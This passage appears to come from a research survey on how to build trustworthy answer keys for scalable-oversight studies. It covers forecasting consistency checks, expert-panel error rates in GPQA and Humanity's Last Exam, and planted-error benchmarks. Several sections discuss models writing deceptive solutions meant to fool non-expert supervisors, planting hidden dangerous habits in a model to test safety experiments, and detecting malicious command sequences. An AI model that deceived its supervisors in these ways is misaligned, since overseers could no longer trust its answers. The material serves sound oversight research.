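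A small exploratory trial used ten claims from a history of European industrialisation, for example that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's. An experienced researcher spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each claim. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each, and she researched eight of the claims, chosen at random. The combined forecast of 19 people interested in forecasting did about as well as giving a 70% chance to an event that happens. Her own initial estimates and the combined forecast of a group of online workers both did about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance.

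The successful group cost an estimated 20% more than asking the researcher directly. The trial could not show the saving expected from the design, because eight of the ten claims were drawn for a verdict and the saving would require many more claims per verdict. The researcher also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their predictions removed, before reaching her conclusions. This may have moved her verdicts towards their forecasts, so a study that needs an independent answer key should keep the forecasters' material from the researcher.

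The answer key here is one person's considered opinion, and another expert might disagree. It resembles the judgements in a real oversight gap more closely than an election result does, but a model trained to predict it would still be a human simulator, though of a better-informed human. The design works better for measuring whether quick supervision agrees with slow supervision.

### Checking forecasts before they resolve

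A researcher can find some errors in forecasts before the outcomes are known, because probabilities must be consistent with each other. The chances that an event will and will not happen must add up to 100%. An event cannot be more likely to happen by 2028 than by 2030, and two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Fluri and colleagues checked GPT-4's forecasts for consistency and found that some had sports records getting worse over time, which is impossible. They also used the same idea to find contradictions in a chess engine's evaluations.

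Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a treaty will be signed and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't be. These add up to 120%, so at least one forecast must be off by ten percentage points or more, whatever the true probability is. A researcher can work this out without knowing anything about the treaty, which makes this check useful for questions that may never resolve. However, it doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

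Passing such checks is only weak evidence of accuracy. A model that assigns 50% to every event and its opposite passes the first check perfectly, and so does a model whose forecasts are coherent but confidently wrong. Training a model to pass the checks could make it more consistent without making it more accurate. A consistency score should therefore never replace the resolved outcomes, though it can help identify which forecasts to examine more closely before those outcomes are known.

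ForecastBench's paired questions test a similar skill against real outcomes. GPT-4o, the best model on these questions in 2024, had a Brier score of 0.130 (lower is better) on a set that included them. The organisers had not asked the superforecasters about pairs, so they multiplied the superforecasters' separate forecasts together as if the events were unrelated, which gave a score of 0.076. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tests on linked events because a safety assessment has to combine many findings that could all be wrong together, and treating them as independent makes the conclusion too confident.

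### Delay and what resolves cleanly

The wait for questions to resolve limits what researchers can ask in live studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 "near-term" questions from 2022, which had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. That is useful to know about supervisors, but any AI model tested in 2022 would have been long out of date by the time the questions resolved. ForecastBench's ten-year questions from 2024 will resolve in 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines and those from datasets.

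Requiring an unambiguous answer further narrows the range of questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises the main benchmarks for asking about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which are easy to look up but of little interest to people making decisions. Even when questions are carefully worded, organisers often have to cancel them or settle disputes about them. Automatic resolution adds mistakes, and Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% when an AI search tool determines the outcomes.

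In forecasting, the supervisor's main difficulty is a lack of evidence, as it is for a judge without the source text. Forecasting is therefore a good test of whether a supervisor can weigh incomplete evidence and a persuasive model's advice, but a weaker test of whether the supervisor can follow a difficult argument. Research predictions are more representative of tasks beyond a supervisor's ability to judge, because the supervisor must understand the experiment to predict its result.

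Many decisions depend on conditional questions, such as whether an AI system would cause a serious accident if a company released it. If the company doesn't release it, the question never resolves. If supervisors stop the releases that look most dangerous, the answer key will contain outcomes only for systems they considered safe, so they can't use it to check whether they were wrong to reject the others. Success on ordinary questions also may not carry over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, says that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the institute is working on a better measure.

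## Expert panels

Many questions, such as which diagnosis best fits a set of symptoms or how to translate an ancient inscription, can't be settled by an event or certified by a procedure. For these, researchers can ask several specialists and use their combined answer as the answer key. Panels can cover any field that has experts, which is a wider range than mathematics, code or forecasts. They also supply the answers in sandwiching studies. But experts make mistakes, and sometimes all the experts on a panel make the same mistake.

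### Running a panel

1. Recruit specialists in the narrow field of each question, preferably people who trained in different places.
2. Have each of them answer alone, without seeing the proposed answer, and write down their reasons.
3. Compare the answers.
4. Send disagreements to an adjudicator, a further expert who reads everyone's reasons and decides whether somebody slipped, the question is unclear, or the matter is still open.
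5. Put whatever the adjudicator cannot settle into an undecided class, with a note of why. Forcing an answer adds errors to the key, and deleting the item hides how much the panel could not judge.

The second step matters most because an expert who reads a proposed answer with a fluent explanation may approve it without working through the problem, which makes the expert a weak supervisor too.

Experts' written reasons can later be used to check whether a judge reached the right verdict for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had either confirmed each solution or marked its specific errors. With the errors marked, researchers can detect a judge who rejects a flawed proof because of a harmless step. Most earlier studies of oversight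 checked only the verdict, so they would have counted that judge as correct.

### GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), from 2023, is the best-known answer key of this type. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts, who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognized. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

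Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right. The non-experts did about as well as someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest, so searching the web helped them little. They therefore make good weak supervisors, even without a time limit or a hidden text.

The experts' score is harder to interpret because when an expert disagrees with the answer key, either the expert or the question writer may be wrong. GPQA Diamond is a subset meant to have fewer errors in its answer key. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it contains the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

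Requiring two experts to match the answer key filters out most wrong keys when the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the question writer's, but far fewer when they share the writer's misconception. Suppose writers record the wrong answer to 100 of 1,000 questions, and each expert matches a correct key 70% of the time. About 441 correctly keyed questions will pass both experts. If the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, each might match a wrong key 15% of the time, and only about two wrongly keyed questions will pass. But if the writer's mistake is a common misconception in the field, each expert might repeat it 60% of the time. Then about 36 wrongly keyed questions will pass, and 7.5% of the passing questions will have wrong keys, down only slightly from 10% before the check.

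### When the student outscores the experts

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra. Experts scored 65%, but that figure is not directly comparable because it covers all 448 questions, while Diamond includes only questions that the experts who checked them answered correctly. The questions have also been public for years, so a model may remember some answers. Still, Astra probably answers such questions better than a typical expert.

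The key is still useful because it combines the work of a writer and two other experts, so it can be more accurate than any one of them. A student can beat individual experts and still make more mistakes than the key. The key becomes hard to use as a test when the student disagrees with it about as rarely as the key is wrong. A student that scores 96% on the Diamond set disagrees with the key on about eight questions. When Recchia and colleagues had new experts check the set, those experts disagreed with the question writers on some items and marked seven as unreliable. The student might therefore have been wrong about all eight questions or about only one.

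Model answers alone cannot settle whether a benchmark's answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in many models' answers to look for suspicious items and flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions it analysed. Typically, weaker models answered these questions almost at random, while stronger ones converged on an option that the key marks as wrong. According to the study, GPQA's writers designed their wrong options to attract people in this way. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, though, so somebody with the right expertise has to work through each question.

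The answer key is still excellent for studying non-expert supervisors, because most of the non-experts who tried each Diamond question got it wrong, while the key is probably wrong on only a few. However, it can no longer rank two students that both score above 95%. It is also nearly useless for studying experts as supervisors, because the Diamond set excludes every question that the experts who checked it got wrong.

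### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, 2026) describes a larger and harder set, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, which range from mathematics to the syllables of Biblical Hebrew. The organisers tested each question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review, which narrowed them to 6,000 candidates and then to the published set.

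The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they graded submissions that already included an answer and an explanation. They did not have to verify the whole explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions, and that the literature supported about half of the answers while about 20% depended on interpretation.

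One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The recorded answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that theory predicts it would be a solid rather than a gas, and that published tables of the gases on Earth omit it. Another recorded answer was that snakeflies, a type of insect, feed on nectar as adults. FutureHouse found no good source for this, but that is weaker evidence against the answer than a source contradicting it would be, and the writer said in the explanation that several papers report it.

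HLE's organisers then ran their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. They consider the one-expert rule close to FutureHouse's, and FutureHouse's estimate ranges from about 25% to 33%. Much of the dispute is therefore over how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful.

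Neither figure is exactly the answer key's error rate, because dissenting experts and published papers can also be wrong. The organisers say that 18% is in line with other expert-level benchmarks. Even if so, with such a key, as with the original FrontierMath answers, many of the mistakes recorded for a supervisor could be errors in the key.

### How selecting for failure collects wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the recorded answer is wrong. A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails therefore keeps nearly every question with a wrong recorded answer, along with a small share of the others.

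HLE's published totals show how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and the writers were wrong on 5% of them, or 3,500. The models would have failed nearly all of those, whatever they knew. If all 3,500 were among the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers, 27% of the questions the reviewers saw would have been wrong. This is only an illustration, because some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones and the reviewers must have removed some errors. Still, the audits could have found what they did even if the writers were careful.

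The effect grows as models improve. If the models had solved 98% of the questions with correct answer keys, only 1,330 of those would have passed the filter, and 72% of all questions that passed would have had wrong answer keys. HLE also offered prizes for the best questions, which gave contributors a reason to keep adjusting a question until the models failed.

GPQA Diamond uses a similar filter, since most non-experts must fail each question, but it guards against wrong recorded answers by also requiring that two experts reach the recorded answer on their own. Anyone who selects hard questions this way, or searches an existing dataset for items on which a supervisor and the key disagree, should afterwards check the selected questions with experts who have not seen the answers.

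### Sorting HLE into three classes

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and explanation. Several AI models then attempted the question eight times each, and in-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence. If a question's fault looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and an in-house expert chose between them or combined them.

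| Class | Items | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 668 | 26.7% | Question and answer are sound as published |
| Revised | 1,143 | 45.7% | Reviewers corrected a fault without changing what the item tests |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% | Reviewers could not establish whether the item is valid |

Zhai and colleagues also revised items whose only fault was in the written explanation, which does not affect a model's score, so the table does not show that 46% of HLE's answers were wrong.

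Where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer, scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. Such a rise would be expected if the models had been right and the answer key wrong. The rise could also be partly circular, because AI models helped to find the faults and suggest repairs, and reviewers may have moved some answers towards the models' answers. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, but Qwen3-Max gained 34 points, about the same as its competitors, so the revisions do not seem to favour it.

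Reviewers classed an item as uncertain if it depended on unusual assumptions, experts could not resolve a disagreement about it, it needed an authoritative outside source, or nobody available had the right knowledge. The last two reasons reflect the limits of the review and may account for many of the cases. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among the items that failed the first check, reviewers were unsure about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities, but could usually tell whether an answer in mathematics or biology was right or wrong.

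Questions in the uncertain class may therefore still have answers. Zhai and colleagues label each uncertain item with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so that others can continue the work. Other panels should label their uncertain items the same way.

A study that uses such a key should also report how much the undecided items could change its result. Suppose a student answers 80% of the 1,811 verified and revised items correctly. Its accuracy on all 2,500 could be anywhere from 58%, if it gets every undecided item wrong, to 86%, if it gets them all right. The undecided items are probably closer to the real oversight gap than the ones the panel could settle.

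### Majority votes and shared errors

If three experts are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If its members' errors are independent, the panel gets 89.6% of the questions right, and adding enough members can bring its accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. Real experts share textbooks, teachers and assumptions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

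Suppose half of each expert's errors are shared by everyone in the field. On 10% of the questions, every expert is wrong, so voting cannot help. On the other 90%, each expert independently errs on one question in nine, which keeps the individual error rate at 20%. A majority of three such experts is correct on 96.6% of those questions, and therefore on about 87% of all questions (0.9 × 0.966).

| Panel size | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, half of errors shared |
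|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Very large | Nearly 100% | Just under 90% |

When experts share errors, expanding a panel from three to seven raises accuracy by less than three points, and no panel of any size exceeds 90%. The money for the extra experts would be better spent on experts from a different tradition, or on another source of answers for part of the set.

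Shared errors also make unanimity weaker evidence. With independent errors, three experts who all agree are right 98.5% of the time. With half of the errors shared, they are right only 86% of the time, while a two-to-one majority is right 89% of the time, because a split vote rules out an error shared by the whole field. An undecided class that contains only split votes will therefore miss the errors that the whole field shares.

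A researcher cannot tell from the panel's answers alone how many errors the experts share. Two experts from the panel with shared errors would agree on 82% of questions, as would two experts who are each right 90% of the time and err independently. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs some questions in the same field with answers from another source, such as unpublished experimental results. If the experts often give the same wrong answer to those questions, they probably share errors on the rest too.

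These figures assume two options. With four, experts who err independently will often choose different wrong answers, so the most popular answer is correct more often than the table suggests, although shared errors still set the same limit on accuracy.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may be unable to identify a patient's illness but still be sure that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

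Each question has $K$ options, and each option belongs to one specialist. For every question, the researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is the answer. A yes gives an ordinary label, while a no only rules out that option.

Suppose there are four options and 1,000 questions on which a specialist said no. A model that answers correctly never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. A model that answers wrongly has picked one of three wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so the two coincide a third of the time. If the model picked the ruled-out option on 100 questions, it was probably wrong on about 300, and its accuracy is about 70%. In general, if $q$ is the share of questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

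$$\hat{A} = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The choice must be random because specialists who chose for themselves would tend to rule out absurd options that no model picks. Then $q$ would be 1, and the formula would give every model 100%.

A no carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more labels. To match the precision of $n$ ordinary labels on a model with accuracy $A$, it needs

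$$\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$$

Matching the precision of ordinary labels, which give the correct answer, takes more labels if each one only rules out a wrong option. It takes nearly four times as many when questions have four options and the model is 70% accurate, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. On GPQA, Yin and colleagues used 120 labels that ruled out an option to estimate a small model's accuracy at 59.2%, very close to the 59.5% from the full answer key. The close match was partly luck, because the typical standard error was about 9 points, compared with 4 for 120 ordinary labels. Combining both kinds of label reduced the standard error to about 3 points.

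Yin and colleagues generated the labels in these tests from existing answer keys, not from specialists, so the results support the mathematics but not the assumption that specialists are reliable when they reject an answer. Suppose specialists with four-option questions wrongly reject the correct answer one time in ten and never accept a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time will then appear to be right 64% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right only 86% of the time. The error is therefore larger for more capable models, which are the ones researchers most need the method for.

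The method also estimates only average accuracy over many questions, not the answer to each one. That is still enough to compare a student with its supervisor. A researcher can collect the questions on which the two disagree and apply the formula to both sets of answers to estimate how often each is right, without a full answer key. Each question must have a fixed list of options that divides neatly among specialists. Yin and colleagues suggest software debugging as a practical case, because the engineers responsible for each component may be able to say that a fault did not start there.

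### When experts disagree

Experts can disagree about a question that has a definite answer, as mathematicians may over an unproved conjecture. Experts can also agree on a question that has no single answer, if they all interpret it the same way. An adjudicator therefore has to find out why the experts disagree.

| Cause of disagreement | How to recognise it | What to put in the key |
|---|---|---|
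| One expert slipped | The expert withdraws the answer after reading the others' reasons | The remaining answer |
| The question has two readings | Each expert accepts the other's answer under the other's reading | Both answers, or a reworded question put to new experts |
| Evidence is missing | The experts agree on what would settle the matter | Undecided, with a note of the missing evidence |
| The experts apply different standards | They agree on the facts and on the reading, but still differ | The spread of answers |

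The experts should read one another's reasons without names attached, since a junior expert may otherwise withdraw a correct answer out of deference to a senior one.

Ambiguous questions are a common problem even in factual tests. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) reports on a benchmark about British public health guidance. Human reviewers checked 800 questions and estimated that 5.5% of the full set were ambiguous or invalid, mostly because a second option was as good as the recorded answer. A model that understood the guidance perfectly would match the recorded answer on about half of those, so the highest realistic score is about 97%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts ambiguous questions separately from those whose recorded answer is wrong. The distinction is useful because an ambiguous question needs clearer wording or a second accepted answer, while a wrong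 answer needs replacing.

The right repair isn't always obvious. One HLE question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say what share of the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The recorded answer was slightly less than 1, because rounding on real hardware makes the two copies differ a little. Zhai and colleagues classed this as an error and changed the answer to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could reasonably defend the original answer, and adding "in theory" to the question would have removed the disagreement.

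Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks usually combine several of these causes. Suppose a panel must decide whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe enough to release. Some members may doubt that the experiments would have detected a dangerous habit. Others may accept the experiments but consider the remaining risk too high. A researcher could investigate the first doubt, which concerns a fact, by planting such a habit in a copy of the model and repeating the experiments. Whether the remaining risk is too high has no correct answer until somebody states how much risk is acceptable. Asking the two questions separately lets the panel settle part of the task and identify the part it cannot settle.

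When experts still disagree because they apply different standards, a majority vote would produce a misleading answer key. If six out of ten experts favour release and four oppose it, recording "release" as the truth would mark four informed people as wrong. A study can instead record the six-to-four split and test whether the student predicts it. This measures how well the student knows expert opinion, so a human simulator, which predicts what people would say, would score just as well.

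## Tasks built with a known solution

When experts apply different standards, no panel can supply a single correct answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the answer first and building the task around it. For example, someone who changes a plus sign to a minus sign in a correct calculation knows exactly where the error is. The approach works for many kinds of material, including exam questions, research papers and AI models.

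| What the researcher builds | What the researcher knows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work with a planted fault | Where the fault is | The change may do no harm, or the work may contain other faults |
| An ordinary question with a misleading feature added | The right answer, and the answer the feature favours | Real tasks may mislead people in other ways |
| A model trained to follow a wrong rule in a marked context | The right answer, and the rule behind the wrong one | A model that learned to mislead by accident may work differently |

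### Planting errors in research papers

Judging whether a paper's evidence supports its claims is a fuzzy task, and few other sources can supply answers for it. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors into machine-learning papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs. It started from 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The tested models were unlikely to have seen such recent papers, and peer review should have removed some of the original mistakes.

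Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each produced a set of errors in the same way:

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that they undermine the claim, and explains the error.
3. A fresh copy of the model discards changes that openly admit an error or only point out an existing weakness.
4. Another copy discards errors that it expects an AI reviewer to notice more than about 20% of the time.
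5. Another copy searches the altered paper for the error, knowing that somebody has tried to break a claim. If it succeeds, the researchers discard the error.
6. The researchers turn the altered papers into PDFs and keep one error per paper, chosen at random.

| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing those that looked easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
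| After removing those that did not fit the original text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing those the model found | 1,560 | 632 |
| In the final set, one per paper | 448 | 265 |

One of the papers studies reviewers who collude to review each other's work. In the original, a reviewer's bid for a paper doubles the score that decides who reviews it. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. At the average text similarity in one of the paper's datasets, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 in the original, but only to 0.36 in the altered version. Bids that weak make it hard to believe the paper's claim that colluders could get assigned up to 30% of their partners' papers.

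The example also shows how a planted error can differ from a real one. Gemini kept the results of experiments that used the original formula. Experiments with the weaker formula would probably have produced weaker results, so the altered paper contains a mismatch between method and results that a real mistake might not produce. A reader can suspect this mismatch but can't confirm it without rerunning the experiments.

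### How often models find the errors

Each model under test read the PDF and flagged up to ten passages as seriously wrong, with the worst first. It scored a hit if any of them matched a passage affected by the planted error.

| Model tested | Hit with first passage | Hit within ten passages | Gemini's errors, within ten | GPT 5's errors, within ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% | 30.9% |
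| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% | 23.4% | 13.6% |

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. GPT 5's errors were harder than Gemini's for every model. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT 5 may write subtler errors, or that Gemini may have let more easy ones through. The second explanation is plausible because GPT 5 discarded 81% of its valid errors for looking too easy, while Gemini discarded only 16%. Filtering both sets with the same model would help distinguish the two explanations.

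The ranking also depends on how many passages a model returns. GPT 5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine and Gemini four. Every paper contained a planted error and the scoring did not penalize false alarms, so returning more passages could only help. When only the first passage counts, GPT 5 and Grok 4 score almost the same. A study of supervisors should include unaltered papers, because otherwise a supervisor who objects to everything will look perceptive.

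The scoring checked which passage a model flagged, but not why. In the collusion paper, the headline results are among the passages that count as correct, so a model that doubted them for an unrelated reason would have been marked correct. A model that found a genuine mistake by the paper's authors, however, got no credit. The builder of such a task knows that one fault is present, but doesn't know whether the rest of the work is sound.

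People examined 59 planted errors from each model and judged 53 of Gemini's (90%) and 57 of GPT 5's (97%) to be valid. The others restated an assumption, reframed a simplification or drew attention to a limitation that the paper already had. Discarding every error that a model can find raises the proportion of invalid ones, because a competent reviewer finds nothing wrong with a harmless change, so it tends to survive the filter. Humanity's Last Exam collected wrong answers for the same reason. People should therefore check the errors that remain.

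The filter for easy errors is not very reliable either. GPT 5 found 31% of its own errors in the final test, although the researchers had already discarded every one it found on its first attempt. The final test counted matches more leniently, and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

### Errors that experts have checked

In FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues relied much more on experts, and not all of the errors were deliberate. For the medical questions, they used mistakes GPT-4 made on its own. For law, surgery and Lojban, they asked models to argue for each of two answers to a question, so the models had to defend a wrong answer but chose how. For mathematics and science, GPT-4 inserted errors into correct solutions or wrote deceptive ones.

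Recchia and colleagues checked each set of questions in a way that suited its subject. Two clinicians answered each medical question without the answer key, taking a median of 29 minutes. The researchers marked 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician reached the recorded answer. Specialists revised 165 of the 198 deceptive science solutions to try to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. For the mathematics set, the researchers reviewed GPT-4's errors themselves and kept 95 of the original 187 questions. In four of those 95, the corrupted solution still reached the right answer, so checking only the final answer would have missed the error.

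The conference version of the study (Recchia et al., 2026) compares how well models and human experts describe the specific error in a flawed argument.

| Material | Where the flawed reasoning came from | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments that misjudge a program | GPT-4, sometimes told which side to argue | 77% | 60% |
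| Arguments that judge a program correctly for a wrong reason | GPT-4, sometimes told which side to argue | 40% | 26% |
| Law | Models arguing for each answer | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | Models arguing for each answer | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | Models arguing for each answer | 82% | 85% |
| Mathematics and related subjects | Errors GPT-4 inserted | 87% | Not measured |
| Graduate-level science | Deceptive solutions, mostly revised by experts | 69% | Not measured |

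Recchia and colleagues conclude that models already perform at or above conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. The medical estimate is conservative because it comes from individual clinicians, while the answer key combines the views of several, and because the questions were ones that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. Experts scored only 26% on cases where the verdict was correct but the reasons were wrong, perhaps because they noticed different problems in the same argument. Another AI model decided whether each description matched the expert's, and it may have favoured some styles of explanation.

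The best models in that comparison were from 2025, so current models probably have even less room for improvement on the datasets. The datasets are still useful when the supervisor is weaker than an expert. Llama 3.3 70B did clearly worse than other models on several of them, which makes it a suitable weak supervisor.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

*Mycelium* (2026), a review of methods for detecting false statements by AI models, separates natural errors from synthetic ones and adds a category between them, semi-natural errors. Researchers produce these by making it more likely that a model will make its own mistake, for example by withholding text it needs to answer a question. This gives researchers less control than planting an error, but the result should look more like a real one.

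A few studies have tested the same reviewers or models on planted and real faults, with mixed results.

| Task | Success on planted faults | Success on real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting faulty circuit designs (12 models) | 98% | 94% |
| Withholding wrong answers drawn from a database | 70–100%, depending on the kind of error | 44% |
| Finding the root cause of a data fault (GPT-5) | 43% | 70% |

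The circuit comparison in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) is the cleanest because it uses the same 42 designs for both kinds of bug. Reviewers missed 28 of 504 bugs that an AI model wrote by mistake, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A planted bug typically swaps one operator for another, which leaves a single visible clue, whereas the AI-written bugs sit in code that a model generated to look right. A test with only planted bugs would have understated the rate at which reviewers miss AI-written bugs by a factor of about three.

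The database figures come from *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tests an automatic check on answers to users' questions. The check withheld every planted error of the kinds that fixed rules could detect, and 70 to 90% of those that needed an AI judge. But it also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the correct answers used for comparison, so the 44% of real errors it withheld is barely more than its rate for correct answers. The results on planted errors could not have predicted this.

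Planted faults can also be harder than real ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better on real faults in data-processing systems than on planted ones, while the weakest model did equally badly on both. Almost all the real faults were logic mistakes that caused no visible failure, and the planted set contained none of this kind. There were only ten real faults, so the success rates on them are rough. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which suggests that planted faults may be adequate for comparing models even when they poorly predict how often a model will succeed.

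Checking that planted flaws look realistic is a weaker test than checking that they are as hard to find as real ones. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), raters who did not know which gaps in a set of research plans were planted called 91% of the planted gaps and 93% of the real ones plausible. The bugs planted in machine-learning code for *BuggyMLE* (2026) were less convincing. Claude Opus 5 rated 364 planted bugs by how plausibly a competent engineer could have made them by accident. The average was 3.4 out of 5, and 21 bugs got the lowest score because they looked like sabotage.

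Researchers also need to check that the faults they call real were not planted. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that a weakness AI debuggers showed on planted bugs also appeared on 40 examples from another collection. The paper describes that collection both as synthetic and as drawn from real fixes, so the comparison may not include any natural bugs.

If one model plants every fault, a student trained on those faults could learn to find new ones by recognizing that model's habits, without judging the work. Using several models to plant faults, and keeping one model's faults out of training for use as a test, would expose this. A study can also use planted faults for development only. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) did so because its natural examples contained few clear violations, and it kept all planted ones out of the final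 test.

### Adding a misleading feature

A researcher can leave the question and its answers unchanged and add something that tempts the judge towards one of the answers. The altered mathematics problems of Canavan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In one version, a professor endorses a randomly chosen one of the two solutions.

The professor's answer differs from the key on half of the items, so a model that always gives the professor's answer will score 50%. The items where the two differ need a separate score. For example, a method whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% might now be right on 90% of the items where the professor is right and only 50% of those where the professor is wrong.

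The methods have no labels for the task itself and ran on two versions of Llama 3.1. Several use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

| Method | How it decides what is true |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Compares the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false" |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Adds examples labelled with the model's own earlier answers |
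| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Looks for a pattern in the activations that gives "this is true" and "this is false" opposite, confident scores |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uses the pattern along which those two versions differ most |
| Easy-to-hard training | Learns a pattern from labelled easy questions (which of two numbers is larger) and applies it to the hard task |
| Combinations | Trains on both CCS and the easy labels, or takes a weighted vote of many patterns |

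For comparison, Canavan and colleagues also gave some methods the true labels, which shows how much the model could have revealed with perfect supervision.

Adding a professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and a change of tense by no more than 2. Testing only punctuation and tense would have made the methods look robust.

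Two other datasets already contain competing features. LIAR, the set of political statements mentioned earlier, has labels for factual accuracy and unrelated labels for political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except the votes that combined many PCA patterns gave answers that matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

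### Unbalanced examples and questions without answers

Canavan and colleagues also varied the proportion of safe examples in the training data. Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless code to learn from, but tests usually contain equal numbers of each. Their sequences each contained ten computer commands, and the malicious ones ended by running malware. They made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences safe. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

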